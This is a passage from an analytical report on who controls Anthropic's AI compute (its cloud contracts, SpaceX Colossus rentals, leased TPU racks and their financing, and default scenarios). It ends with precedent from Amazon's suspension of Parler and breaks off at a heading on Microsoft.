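Rijo quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners". The pool contains Trainium chips, TPUs, and graphics chips from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic built software that assigns each job to a type of chip and a cloud. According to Forlini, Anthropic says this took years of heavy investment. Anthropic also calls compute a shared resource across all its workloads, so the same capacity can serve customers or run research.

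If this is accurate, Anthropic already has the means to shift chips toward research in a takeoff. But it has less to shift than OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates used about half its fleet for research. In the first half of 2026, at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill went to training, research and internal use of Claude. Moving everything else to research would multiply research compute by at most 1.5, or by about 1.3 if the compute used for sales through cloud platforms could not be moved. In either case, Anthropic would lose much of its revenue and still owe the minimums.

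The pool is also probably less uniform than the description suggests. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, so spare chips scattered across three clouds can't easily be added to it. Anthropic still calls Amazon its main training partner, which suggests that it does not spread training evenly. It does not publish its mix of chips or how it divides them between customers and research.

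If one supplier withdrew, pooling would let Anthropic move its most important work to another cloud without first rewriting its software, because Claude runs on several kinds of chips. Anthropic would still have fewer chips in total, and each supplier would own its part of the pool.

Anthropic warns that its suppliers could also gain insight into its compute needs. A supplier that saw customer traffic fall while the chips Anthropic uses stayed busy might guess that Anthropic was concentrating on research, which would particularly interest the cloud company's own AI lab.

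### The five questions

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | Amazon | Google, for the chips it rents out directly | Microsoft, or a company that Microsoft rents from |
| Who decides what runs on them? | Anthropic, except perhaps for cloud-sold Claude | Anthropic, with the same exception | Anthropic, with the same exception |
| Who may end the arrangement? | Anthropic, after an unfixed breach by Amazon; Amazon's rights are not public | Not public for either side | Anthropic, after an unfixed breach by Microsoft or for undelivered capacity; Microsoft's rights are not public |
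| How soon could it end? | April 2036 if both sides keep to it; the time allowed to fix a breach is not public | July 2033 on the same condition | June 2033 on the same condition |
| Where would the capacity go? | Amazon's own models or other customers | DeepMind or other cloud customers | OpenAI, Microsoft's own models or other customers |

For a takeoff of a year or less, it seems right to count these chips as Anthropic's by default. The known contract terms run for years, Anthropic can pay, and Amazon in particular has a lot to lose by cutting it off. Anthropic has a weaker claim to the chips it rents from SpaceX, because those contracts are largely cancelable on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is also starting to lease chips outside the clouds, partly to depend less on its competitors.

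Google's withdrawal could change the order of the leading labs more directly than any other supplier's. Besides 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium, Anthropic was renting roughly 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of other chips from Amazon and Google at the end of 2025. If Google had supplied 300,000 of those and moved them all to DeepMind, DeepMind would have risen from 1.58 million to 1.88 million H100e and passed OpenAI. Anthropic would have fallen to 890,000, less than half of DeepMind's total.

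## Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus clusters

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are much easier to end than its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. From early 2027, either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it has all the promised capacity, while its minimum payments to the three cloud companies together average $34 billion a year.

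xAI, the AI company that Musk merged into SpaceX in 2026, had bought its own chips to train its Grok models and put most of the chips in clusters near Memphis, Tennessee, which it named Colossus. By mid-2026, Anthropic, whose Claude models are among Grok's strongest competitors, was using a large part of those chips.

### Colossus 1 and Colossus II

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced the first deal on 6 May 2026. Anthropic would get all the capacity at Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. It planned to use the capacity for Claude subscribers. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes the chips as a mix of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. Neither company mentioned a price or an end date.

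SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its IPO prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. By then the deal included part of Colossus II, a newer site nearby. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the company would add GB200 chips there throughout June. SpaceX put the total across both sites at about 325,000 chips.

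An H200 can do as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the chips at Colossus 1 come to at least 220,000 H100e. If the other 105,000 chips are all GB200s, at 2.5 H100e each, they add about 260,000. Anthropic was therefore renting at least 480,000 H100e under the June terms, equal to about 40% of the compute it had at the end of 2025.

At that size, $1.25 billion a month works out to at most $3.55 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.34 for 2025, and the 30% rise in rental prices in 2026 explains only a small part of the difference. Anthropic was probably also paying for chips available within weeks and for the option to end the rental early.

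The deal then grew. In late September, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft filing put its spending with SpaceX at up to $84.5 billion. A month later, Anthropic's public filing put the maximum at $120.5 billion. The reported terms don't include a new chip count. If Anthropic pays $3.55 to $4.50 per H100e-hour (Google pays SpaceX the higher rate), $3.1 billion a month would rent 0.9 to 1.2 million H100e, roughly as much compute as Anthropic had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025.

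Anthropic depended heavily on SpaceX even before all of this capacity had arrived. SpaceX reported that "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. That was about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's chips, perhaps a quarter to a third, because it charges more per chip than the cloud companies seem to.

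### Why SpaceX had chips to rent

SpaceX may have rented out Colossus 1 for technical reasons. Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had meant to train large models across three campuses but had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to the other two. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists three problems from that report: delays in sending data to campuses more than 10 miles away, an aging network, and a mix of chip generations. Asianet Newsable adds that SpaceX had built the two newer campuses more uniformly around Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200.

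These problems matter because of how training works. Each chip computes its part of a step, and then the chips exchange results before the next step can start. In simplified form, a step takes

$$T = \max_i t_i + c$$

where $t_i$ is the time that chip $i$ needs for its part and $c$ is the time for the exchange. Mixing chip generations raises the first term. If engineers gave an H100 and a GB200 equal amounts of work, the GB200 would finish in 40% of the time and then wait for the H100. They could give the slower chip less work, but that makes the software harder to write and tune. Distance and an old network raise $c$. Even light in a fiber-optic cable takes about 80 microseconds to travel 10 miles, and a training run may have to exchange data many times per second.

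Running a finished model is much less demanding than training one, since a small group of chips can answer a user's request without waiting for the rest of the cluster. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives this as the reason that Colossus 1 could suit Anthropic's inference but not Grok's training. Anthropic could probably also run small research experiments there, but using Colossus 1 as part of one very large training run would be harder.

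Another explanation is that Grok had too few users. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, when Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion (Roytburg (2026), *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). SpaceX told investors it was earning money from "unused compute capacity". It had also lost many of the people who might have used the chips, including all 11 of xAI's co-founders, who had left within a year, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

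The technical problems can't fully explain the rental, because SpaceX also rented out chips at Colossus II, where it was training Grok 5 and where the hardware was newer and more uniform. Rental prices gave SpaceX a strong reason to rent out those chips rather than keep them for itself. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, told investors in October that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year. This also helps explain why SpaceX could accept short contracts, since an owner that recovers the cost of its chips within a year has much less need for a five-year commitment.

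### Four versions of the exit terms

SpaceX, Musk and Anthropic have described the right to leave in different ways:

| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | Time before either side may give notice | Notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, in its first public prospectus | None mentioned | 90 days | August 2026 |
| 28 May | Musk, on X | 180 days | 90 days | About the end of January 2027 |
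| 1 June | SpaceX, in an amended prospectus | Three months | 90 days | Early November 2026 |
| 26 October | Anthropic, in its registration statement | Until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other | 90 days | April to June 2027, depending on the agreement |

According to the first prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Many reports treated the contract as worth about $45 billion over three years, based on this passage and a payment schedule that ran to May 2029. Musk objected, calling the deal a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period after that. He said SpaceX had not committed to renting out Colossus for years, though it might. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's", he wrote, according to The Standard.

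Four days later, SpaceX added the three-month initial period to its prospectus. Three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, so Musk may have been counting the notice as part of the 180. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* also describes the terms as a commitment of at least six months. But Musk wrote that the notice period came after the 180 days, which would make nine months in total. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* treated the 90 days' notice as available from signing, while the firm's later comparison of the two companies' filings starts the notice about three months in.

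Those early versions became obsolete when Anthropic and SpaceX amended the agreements. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates from the October terms that the first agreement could end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May. These are the earliest possible dates, because Anthropic named only the months in which the initial periods end. If those periods end on the last day of the month, the dates would be about 1 May and the end of June.

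Anthropic could lose the first group of chips as early as January if a party can give notice during the initial period and have it take effect when that period ends. Anthropic's wording doesn't quite rule this out, but most reports assume that the 90-day notice period begins only after the initial period. Outsiders can't check which reading is right, because SpaceX has not filed the agreements.

The new terms give each side a longer guarantee than it had in June, but still a short one compared with the three clouds' contracts. They also make the $120.5 billion ceiling a poor measure of what Anthropic has committed to. If it gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onward, less than a fifth of the ceiling.

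### Could SpaceX easily redeploy the chips?

Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing its agreements with Anthropic. A company must generally publish a contract if its business depends substantially on it. In a letter on 1 June, SpaceX replied that its business didn't depend substantially on the agreements, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice without penalty. It added that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", given the shortage of advanced AI compute, or that SpaceX could use the chips for its own models.

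SpaceX had a legal reason to make this sound easy, since it was arguing that losing Anthropic would do it little harm. Market conditions at the time mostly supported the claim. Within weeks SpaceX had signed Google, and Wccftech reports that Reflection AI, a smaller AI developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July for newer chips at Colossus II.

Anthropic has since become harder to replace. A substitute would have to pay $3.1 billion a month, more than three times what Google pays. The older chips may also be less attractive. According to TecnoAndroid's *Elon Musk*, a November note to investors claimed that SpaceX was already offering others some of Anthropic's capacity from early 2027, at about 4.3 euros (roughly $5) per chip-hour. Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk* attributes the note to SemiAnalysis and reports from it that SpaceX had cut its price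 for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. Musk replied that prices for large linked clusters were rising. He has an interest in this being true, but it doesn't conflict with the note, because the price cut applied to small clusters.

SpaceX's other option, using the chips itself, looks more realistic at Colossus II than at Colossus 1. If Colossus 1 still can't join the other campuses for training, SpaceX could use it for Grok's inference or for smaller experiments. But SpaceX rented the site out partly because it didn't have enough of that work. Musk can still cut off Anthropic's access to the chips without having a good use for them.

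### Musk's claim that he could reclaim the compute

When the deal began, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had kept the right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Neither company's announcement of 6 May mentions such a right, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract does. The exit terms that Cape Fear Advisors quote from both companies' filings do not include it either.

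If the clause exists, its effect would depend on unpublished details, most importantly who decides whether an AI has harmed humanity. If SpaceX decides, the 90-day notice would protect Anthropic only as long as Musk chose to respect it. Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" in February, three months before he rented it his cluster, and in a software takeoff he could argue that a rival's rapidly improving AI was itself a danger. If a court or an outside expert decides, the clause might be nearly useless in an emergency, because the dispute could last longer than the danger.

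The claim could also be an informal warning about what Musk would do. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and said the main risk was Musk changing his mind, regardless of the contract's terms. Since SpaceX runs the sites, it could disconnect the machines before any dispute over its right to do so was settled. That would expose it to damages of unknown size and probably worry Google, its other large tenant.

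In his posts of 28 May, Musk gave a more ordinary reason for taking chips back. He wrote that SpaceX would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but might need the chips if compute became very scarce. This reason is closer to the 90-day right that both companies have described to investors, and it is also likely to apply in a takeoff, when every developer would want more compute.

### Google's rental

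SpaceX disclosed a similar agreement with Google on 5 June. Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour, within the range SpaceX now quotes for small Blackwell clusters. Wccftech places most of the chips at Colossus II.

The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reports that Google could terminate the agreement if it did not have access to the chips by 30 September, after a one-month grace period. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars, equal to about US$30 billion.) Google could also have taken fewer chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In late November, press reports described Google as already paying the monthly fee, so SpaceX probably delivered enough chips to avoid termination.

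Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire* reports that either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. The agreement could therefore end as early as about 31 March 2027, slightly before the first of Anthropic's agreements could end on the usual reading.

Google, the largest owner of AI compute, also rents chips from SpaceX. The Next Web reports that Google called them bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, until it has more chips of its own. If Google uses them that way, a count like Epoch AI's would probably include them in DeepMind's total, because they would be running Gemini. That would raise the total by about 18% from the 1.58 million H100e DeepMind had at the end of 2025. But DeepMind would get no extra research compute unless Google moved other chips to it.

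### The deals in December 2026

Both contracts were in force at the start of December. Under the usual reading of the terms, neither customer could give notice yet. Anthropic expected the last of its promised capacity that month.

Reports disagree about what Anthropic will do next. Its executives reportedly told analysts in November that the deal would not extend beyond the second quarter of 2027, which would fit with giving notice as soon as the initial periods end. The SemiAnalysis note suggested only that Anthropic may not renew its contract for a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. But Musk claimed at a conference on 18 November that Anthropic had told him it was "extremely likely" to keep renting, and that it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that neither company has disclosed any such order.

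Anthropic and Musk were both speaking to investors and had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic was about to list its shares and may have wanted to seem less dependent on a competitor. SpaceX needed to justify spending heavily on new data centers. Both accounts could also be partly right if Anthropic drops the older chips and orders newer ones. SpaceX expects to have only 2.5 to 3 gigawatts in total at the end of 2026, so most of the ten gigawatts doesn't exist yet.

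Musk said on 28 November that Google was also interested in expanding its rental, but he gave no details and Google did not immediately comment (The Business Times, *Elon Musk says Google is interested in renting more computing capacity*).

SpaceX seems to be turning further toward renting. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX has sidelined some of its own AI projects, including its image generator Grok Imagine. Udinmwen also puts the rentals at more than half of SpaceX's revenue, which looks too high. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* shows that SpaceX's whole AI division, including Grok and the programming assistant Cursor, brought in 52% of revenue in the third quarter. The claim may become true once Anthropic pays the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, which is equal to nearly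 two-thirds of SpaceX's total revenue in that quarter.

This gives SpaceX a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. Musk has nonetheless said that SpaceX would be "happy" to take the compute back. That is to be expected from a company that has just told investors about a chip shortage.

### Who controls the rented chips

| | Chips that Anthropic rents | Chips that Google rents |
|---|---|---|
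| Who owns them? | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Who decides what runs on them? | Anthropic | Google |
| Who may end the arrangement? | Either side; SpaceX may also have the right that Musk claimed | Either side |
| How soon could it end? | April to June 2027 on the usual reading, then 90 days after either side gives notice | About 31 March 2027, then 90 days after either side gives notice |
| Where would the capacity go? | Other customers, perhaps including Google, or SpaceX's own models | Other customers, perhaps including Anthropic, or SpaceX's own models |

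The evidence on who decides what runs is strongest for Colossus 1, because Anthropic rents all of it. Tesla Mag reports that Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the contracts. At Colossus II, SpaceX trains its own models near its customers' chips, and it has warned investors of "operational complexity" in balancing customers' needs against its own. This makes a dispute over capacity more likely there, but it doesn't show that SpaceX can interrupt its customers' work.

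These contracts closely resemble Alder's 90-day contract with Harbor in the invented example. An analyst asking who will control the chips next month should credit them to Anthropic. Over the next year, SpaceX is the better answer, because it could take the chips back by June 2027 and then decide who gets them. In December 2026, on the usual reading, Anthropic could expect to keep the chips for at least four months, but once the initial periods are over, it can never be sure of keeping them for more than 90 days.

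Anthropic's own right to end the contract reduces its financial risk but doesn't secure its access to the chips. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic could stop paying SpaceX within months, while it would still owe Amazon, Google and Microsoft their minimum payments. It could also replace SpaceX's chips with cheaper ones as its other suppliers deliver them. A developer worried about overspending might reasonably prefer such a contract, but if chips became much more valuable, the SpaceX chips would be the first part of Anthropic's compute at risk.

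If SpaceX took the chips back for its own lab, SpaceXAI, the gap between the two developers would narrow because Anthropic would lose compute and SpaceXAI would gain it. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, after the rental to Anthropic. The 480,000 H100e in the June terms would have raised that to about 1.6 million, roughly what DeepMind had at the end of 2025. But nearly half of the gain would have come from Colossus 1, which SpaceX had already struggled to use together with its other chips.

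## Chips that labs lease directly

Anthropic has begun to lease chips without going through a cloud company. A finance company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and a data-center company houses them in a building reserved for Anthropic. Anthropic has more control over this hardware than most cloud customers have over theirs. But the finance company keeps title to the chips, and its lenders have a claim on them if Anthropic stops paying.

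Anthropic leases chips directly under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners provide the real estate, power and data-center operations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Payments on Anthropic's five-year equipment lease total $125.2 billion before interest.

### How the chips reach Anthropic

Anthropic first ordered racks of Google's TPUs as a buyer. In December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, confirmed $21 billion of these orders, as The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom* reports. Anthropic would have owned the racks if it had paid for them itself. In June 2026, the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced a different arrangement, in which it would lead $35 billion of financing, in partnership with the investment firm Blackstone, for more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's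 capacity.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how the money moves:

1. Investors commit $34.5 billion in loans to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists to own the equipment.
2. AI XPV Platform draws the loans in about 16 stages and buys racks as they arrive.
3. It leases the racks to Anthropic for five years.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans.

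Epoch AI expects lenders to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027, so roughly 30% of the racks may not be in place by then. At the ratio of chips to power in Google's 2025 cloud deal with Anthropic, a gigawatt can power TPUv7s with the compute of at most about 2.3 million H100s, nearly twice what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

In a larger deal in October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone arranged $63 billion for another new company to buy Broadcom chips and networking gear, which it will lease to Anthropic from 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). This equipment is probably part of the 3.5 gigawatts that Anthropic expects to get through Broadcom from that year. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes that figure from a Broadcom filing.

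CNA gives a higher total for the Broadcom leases, $161.2 billion. The $36 billion difference is close to the size of the June deal, so CNA may have added that lease to the $125.2 billion one. If so, the October financing covers only about half of the $125.2 billion, and the rest still needs lenders.

### What changes from a cloud contract

| | Typical cloud contract | Anthropic's leased TPUs |
|---|---|---|
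| Who runs the machines? | The cloud company | Fluidstack at the first sites |
| Who can install software? | The customer, on top of the cloud company's own software | Probably Anthropic, at every level that Google's TPU software allows |
| Who can enter the site? | The cloud company's staff | Fluidstack's staff, and probably Anthropic's by arrangement |

The last two answers for the leased chips are inferences. Anthropic filed a chip lease with its prospectus, but press accounts of the filing focus on the financial terms. AI XPV Platform exists to hold racks and debts, so it probably has no engineers who could log in to the machines or change their software. A cloud company has such engineers, and it can usually use its own control system to lock a customer out. CoreWeave's bare-metal service for OpenAI is closer to a lease in this respect, although CoreWeave still operates the machines.

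Google keeps some influence because it owns the TPU's design and software, as Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* explains. Anthropic may need Google's help with updates or faults. But Google does not own these racks or run the sites, so it can't disconnect them as it could TPUs in its own data centers.

Fluidstack, a neocloud, could physically disconnect them. It has no leading AI lab that would benefit, and it would lose a very large customer.

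Anthropic may take over more of the work of running its data centers. In June, *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push* relayed reports of more than a dozen preliminary agreements, for over a gigawatt, that would give Anthropic direct control over operating its facilities. Two months later, the financial group Macquarie announced that Theseus Infrastructure would develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. The two plans are compatible if Theseus runs the buildings and Anthropic runs the computers inside.

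### The buildings have separate lenders

Anthropic's leased chips also need buildings, which other companies own and finance with debt. Epoch AI counts five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity, which project companies are building with $15.2 billion of loans. These companies lease the buildings to Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic.

TeraWulf is the developer of one of these sites, Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack's first lease lasts ten years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google has promised either to pay the missed rent and take over the lease or to fund a termination payment that goes toward the project's debt.

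Either response could affect Anthropic even if it had paid Fluidstack on time. If Google took over the lease, a competitor would become the tenant of the building that houses Anthropic's chips. If Google paid to terminate the lease, Anthropic would have to reach a new agreement with TeraWulf or move the racks. Its contract with Fluidstack may protect it against both outcomes, but the public descriptions mostly cover how the lenders get repaid.

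### If Anthropic stops paying

Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can pay Broadcom some of its quarterly lease fees in notes instead of cash, up to a total of $42 billion. Broadcom may convert the notes into shares. They normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying each quarter, Rijo reports.

The notes may be least useful in a crisis. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports Anthropic's warning that certain defaults could make much of the lease due at once and limit Anthropic's ability to pay with the notes. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

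If a lessee defaults, Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for equipment leases, lets the lessor take back the goods without going to court if it can do so peacefully. The lessor may also leave business equipment in place and make it unusable, which for a rack of chips could just mean having the operator cut the power or the network connection. A particular lease can add to or modify these rights.

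A bankruptcy filing would slow repossession. The lessor would generally need a court's permission to take the racks, and Anthropic could keep them while it decided whether to continue the lease. Under Chapter 11, it would usually have to resume paying rent 60 days after filing. A lab that ran out of money could therefore keep its chips for part of a takeoff if it could still pay for power and staff.

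### What Broadcom guarantees

Broadcom's guarantees protect the lenders but don't provide Anthropic with compute after a default. In the June deal, Broadcom can respond to a default by taking over the lease or arranging a sale of the racks. It then covers what the senior lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders, who put in $4.5 billion without a guarantee, charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest senior loan. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of the guarantee, because senior lenders are also repaid first.

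For the October deal, UA.News gives a formula. If $L$ is the lease debt still outstanding and $V$ is what the racks sell for, Broadcom owes

$$\max(0,\ 0.725L - V)$$

Suppose Anthropic defaults with $40 billion outstanding. The guaranteed amount is $29 billion. If the racks sell for $15 billion, Broadcom pays the other $14 billion and the lenders lose $11 billion. If the racks sell for more than $29 billion, Broadcom pays nothing.

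Broadcom expects its liability under this deal to peak at about $43 billion and fall to zero over five years of lease payments, according to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic*. The peak figure is for a case where about $59 billion is outstanding and the racks are worth nothing. Together, the two guarantees could reach $72 billion, more than five times Broadcom's free cash flow in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. The guarantees are unlikely to peak at the same time, and Broadcom calls the chance of having to pay low, but one default could trigger both because they depend on the same customer.

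### Why TPUs are hard to lease again

TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips, because most other developers would first have to adapt their software. Anthropic and Google have already done so, but few other companies could use a gigawatt of TPUs on short notice. Racks also lose value when newer chips do the same job for less money.

Any default by Anthropic would probably come in a bad market. If Anthropic could no longer pay because demand for AI had collapsed, other possible tenants would need fewer chips as well. Google would be the most natural company to take the racks, so DeepMind could end up with them.

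The same problem gives Anthropic some protection, because lenders who can't easily find another user for the racks have good reason to accept late payments or renegotiate. They would have less reason to do so in a takeoff, when many developers might find it worthwhile to adapt their software to the racks.

### CoreWeave's loans against its chips

Lenders also have claims on chips that labs rent through neoclouds. In 2023 CoreWeave announced a $2.3 billion loan secured by its Nvidia chips, and in July 2025 it announced another, for $2.6 billion, to buy equipment for its contract with OpenAI. In these loans, a CoreWeave subsidiary typically holds the chips and the customer contract and repays the lenders from the customer's payments.

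CoreWeave is the borrower, so if it defaulted, OpenAI could lose access to the chips even if it had paid every bill. The lenders would probably want to keep the service running, because OpenAI's monthly payments are likely to be worth more to them than used hardware. But Nvidia chips have many possible users, which makes them better collateral than TPUs and would make it easier for a lender to replace OpenAI as the customer.

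Anthropic faces less of this risk with its leased chips. AI XPV Platform does little besides own racks and collect rent, so as long as Anthropic pays, not much else could make the platform default.

### OpenAI's agreements with chip makers

OpenAI announced agreements with three chip makers in the autumn of 2025, for a total of at least 26 gigawatts. They were at different stages:

| Chip maker | Planned capacity | Status when announced |
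|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | Signed agreement |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs | Term sheet for installing the racks, alongside signed agreements to develop and supply the chips |

A letter of intent or a term sheet records what two companies plan to do, but usually doesn't commit them to the main deal. Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed each gigawatt. Two months later, Nvidia warned investors that it might never sign a final agreement. AMD made a firmer deal and issued OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares that takes effect in stages as OpenAI's purchases grow.

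None of the three announcements settled who would own all the chips. If a cloud company buys AMD chips and rents them to OpenAI, they are ordinary cloud compute. If a finance company buys them instead, OpenAI could end up with a lease like Anthropic's. Apollo names OpenAI as an intended customer of AI XPV Platform, which aims to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, but the $35 billion was for Anthropic alone. Capacity's *How Google's $150bn Anthropic chip deal reshapes AI finance* reports that OpenAI has also discussed a $250 billion guarantee from Nvidia for a campus in Ohio, though these were only talks.

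Anthropic has also signed a supply agreement with AMD. Tom's Hardware reports that the agreement could exceed $20 billion but sets no fixed dollar commitment, and that the first chips are due in 2027.

### The five questions

Anthropic needs both the racks and the buildings, and the answers for the two differ:

| | TPUs under the June lease | Buildings at Lake Mariner |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns them? | AI XPV Platform | TeraWulf's project companies |
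| Who decides what runs there? | Anthropic | Fluidstack controls the space and supplies it to Anthropic |
| Who may end the arrangement? | Either side, but only after a default | Google may pay to end the lease if Fluidstack defaults; other rights are not public |
| How soon could it end? | Five years without a default; possibly weeks after one, or longer in bankruptcy | Ten years without a default; not public after one |
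| Where would the capacity go? | Google or another TPU user | Google, or another tenant |

For a takeoff of a year or less, the racks that are already running should count as Anthropic's, because no cloud company can recall them for its own lab and Anthropic has enough money to keep paying the rent. Anthropic's hold on these racks is stronger than its hold on the compute in its short-notice rental from SpaceX.

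Anthropic might still face financial penalties if it moved most of its compute from customers to research, because its revenue would fall. Under the agreement with Broadcom, missing certain revenue conditions raises the interest on new notes from 9% to 13% and can let Broadcom convert them into shares at 85% of the market price. That would cost Anthropic's shareholders money without taking away any chips. Anthropic's access to racks still on order is less certain. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* reports that Broadcom's filing makes Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts depend on its continued commercial performance.

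## Customers whose cloud access was cut off

There is no public record of a cloud company cutting off a leading AI developer, so the evidence on how fast a supplier can act comes from disputes with other customers. A 2026 order by the US defense department, read literally, would have made Anthropic's cloud suppliers choose between Anthropic and the military.

### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, ran on Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Parler claimed 15 million accounts, according to *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* on Eric Goldman's blog. AWS had told Parler several times that users' posts broke its acceptable-use policy. Parler didn't deny this but said it was working on the problem.

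On 9 January 2021, three days after a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the company's account just before midnight the next day. In the email, AWS cited 98 posts that it had reported over the previous weeks and promised to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move it elsewhere. AWS suspended the account on 10 January.

Parler sued the following day. Its contract, AWS's standard customer agreement, gave a customer 30 days to fix a material breach before AWS could end the agreement, and Parler complained that it had received less than 30 hours. But the next clause let AWS end the agreement immediately, on notice, whenever it had the right to suspend service, and AWS could suspend service as soon as it determined that the customer was in breach. AWS could therefore skip the 30-day period for nearly any material breach.

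Parler asked for an emergency order to restore its service. The court treated this as a request for a preliminary injunction, a court order requiring one side to do or stop doing something until the court can rule on the whole case. Parler had to show that it would probably win, that without the injunction it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, that fairness favored it over AWS, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. A weaker legal case could be enough if Parler would suffer far more without the injunction than AWS would with it.

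Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January to order Amazon to restore Parler's service, calling it "not a close call", according to The Westerner's *Parler loses bid to require Amazon to restore service* (2021), a reposted news report. She found Parler unlikely to win any of its three claims: breach of contract, antitrust violation, and unlawful interference with its business. Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services* quotes her rejecting the idea that the public interest favored making AWS host violent content. She did not dismiss the underlying claims, NTD reports, but Parler dropped the suit in March and sued again in state court.

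On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones site that relied on a Russian-owned service, as Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle*. Parler had said publicly that it would be back by the end of January, and Public Citizen expected its return to make the injunction question moot (*District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*). It relaunched on 15 February, 36 days after the suspension. Parler claimed that AWS's rejection had scared off other hosting companies, so some of the delay may have come from finding a willing host rather than from moving the software.

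### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

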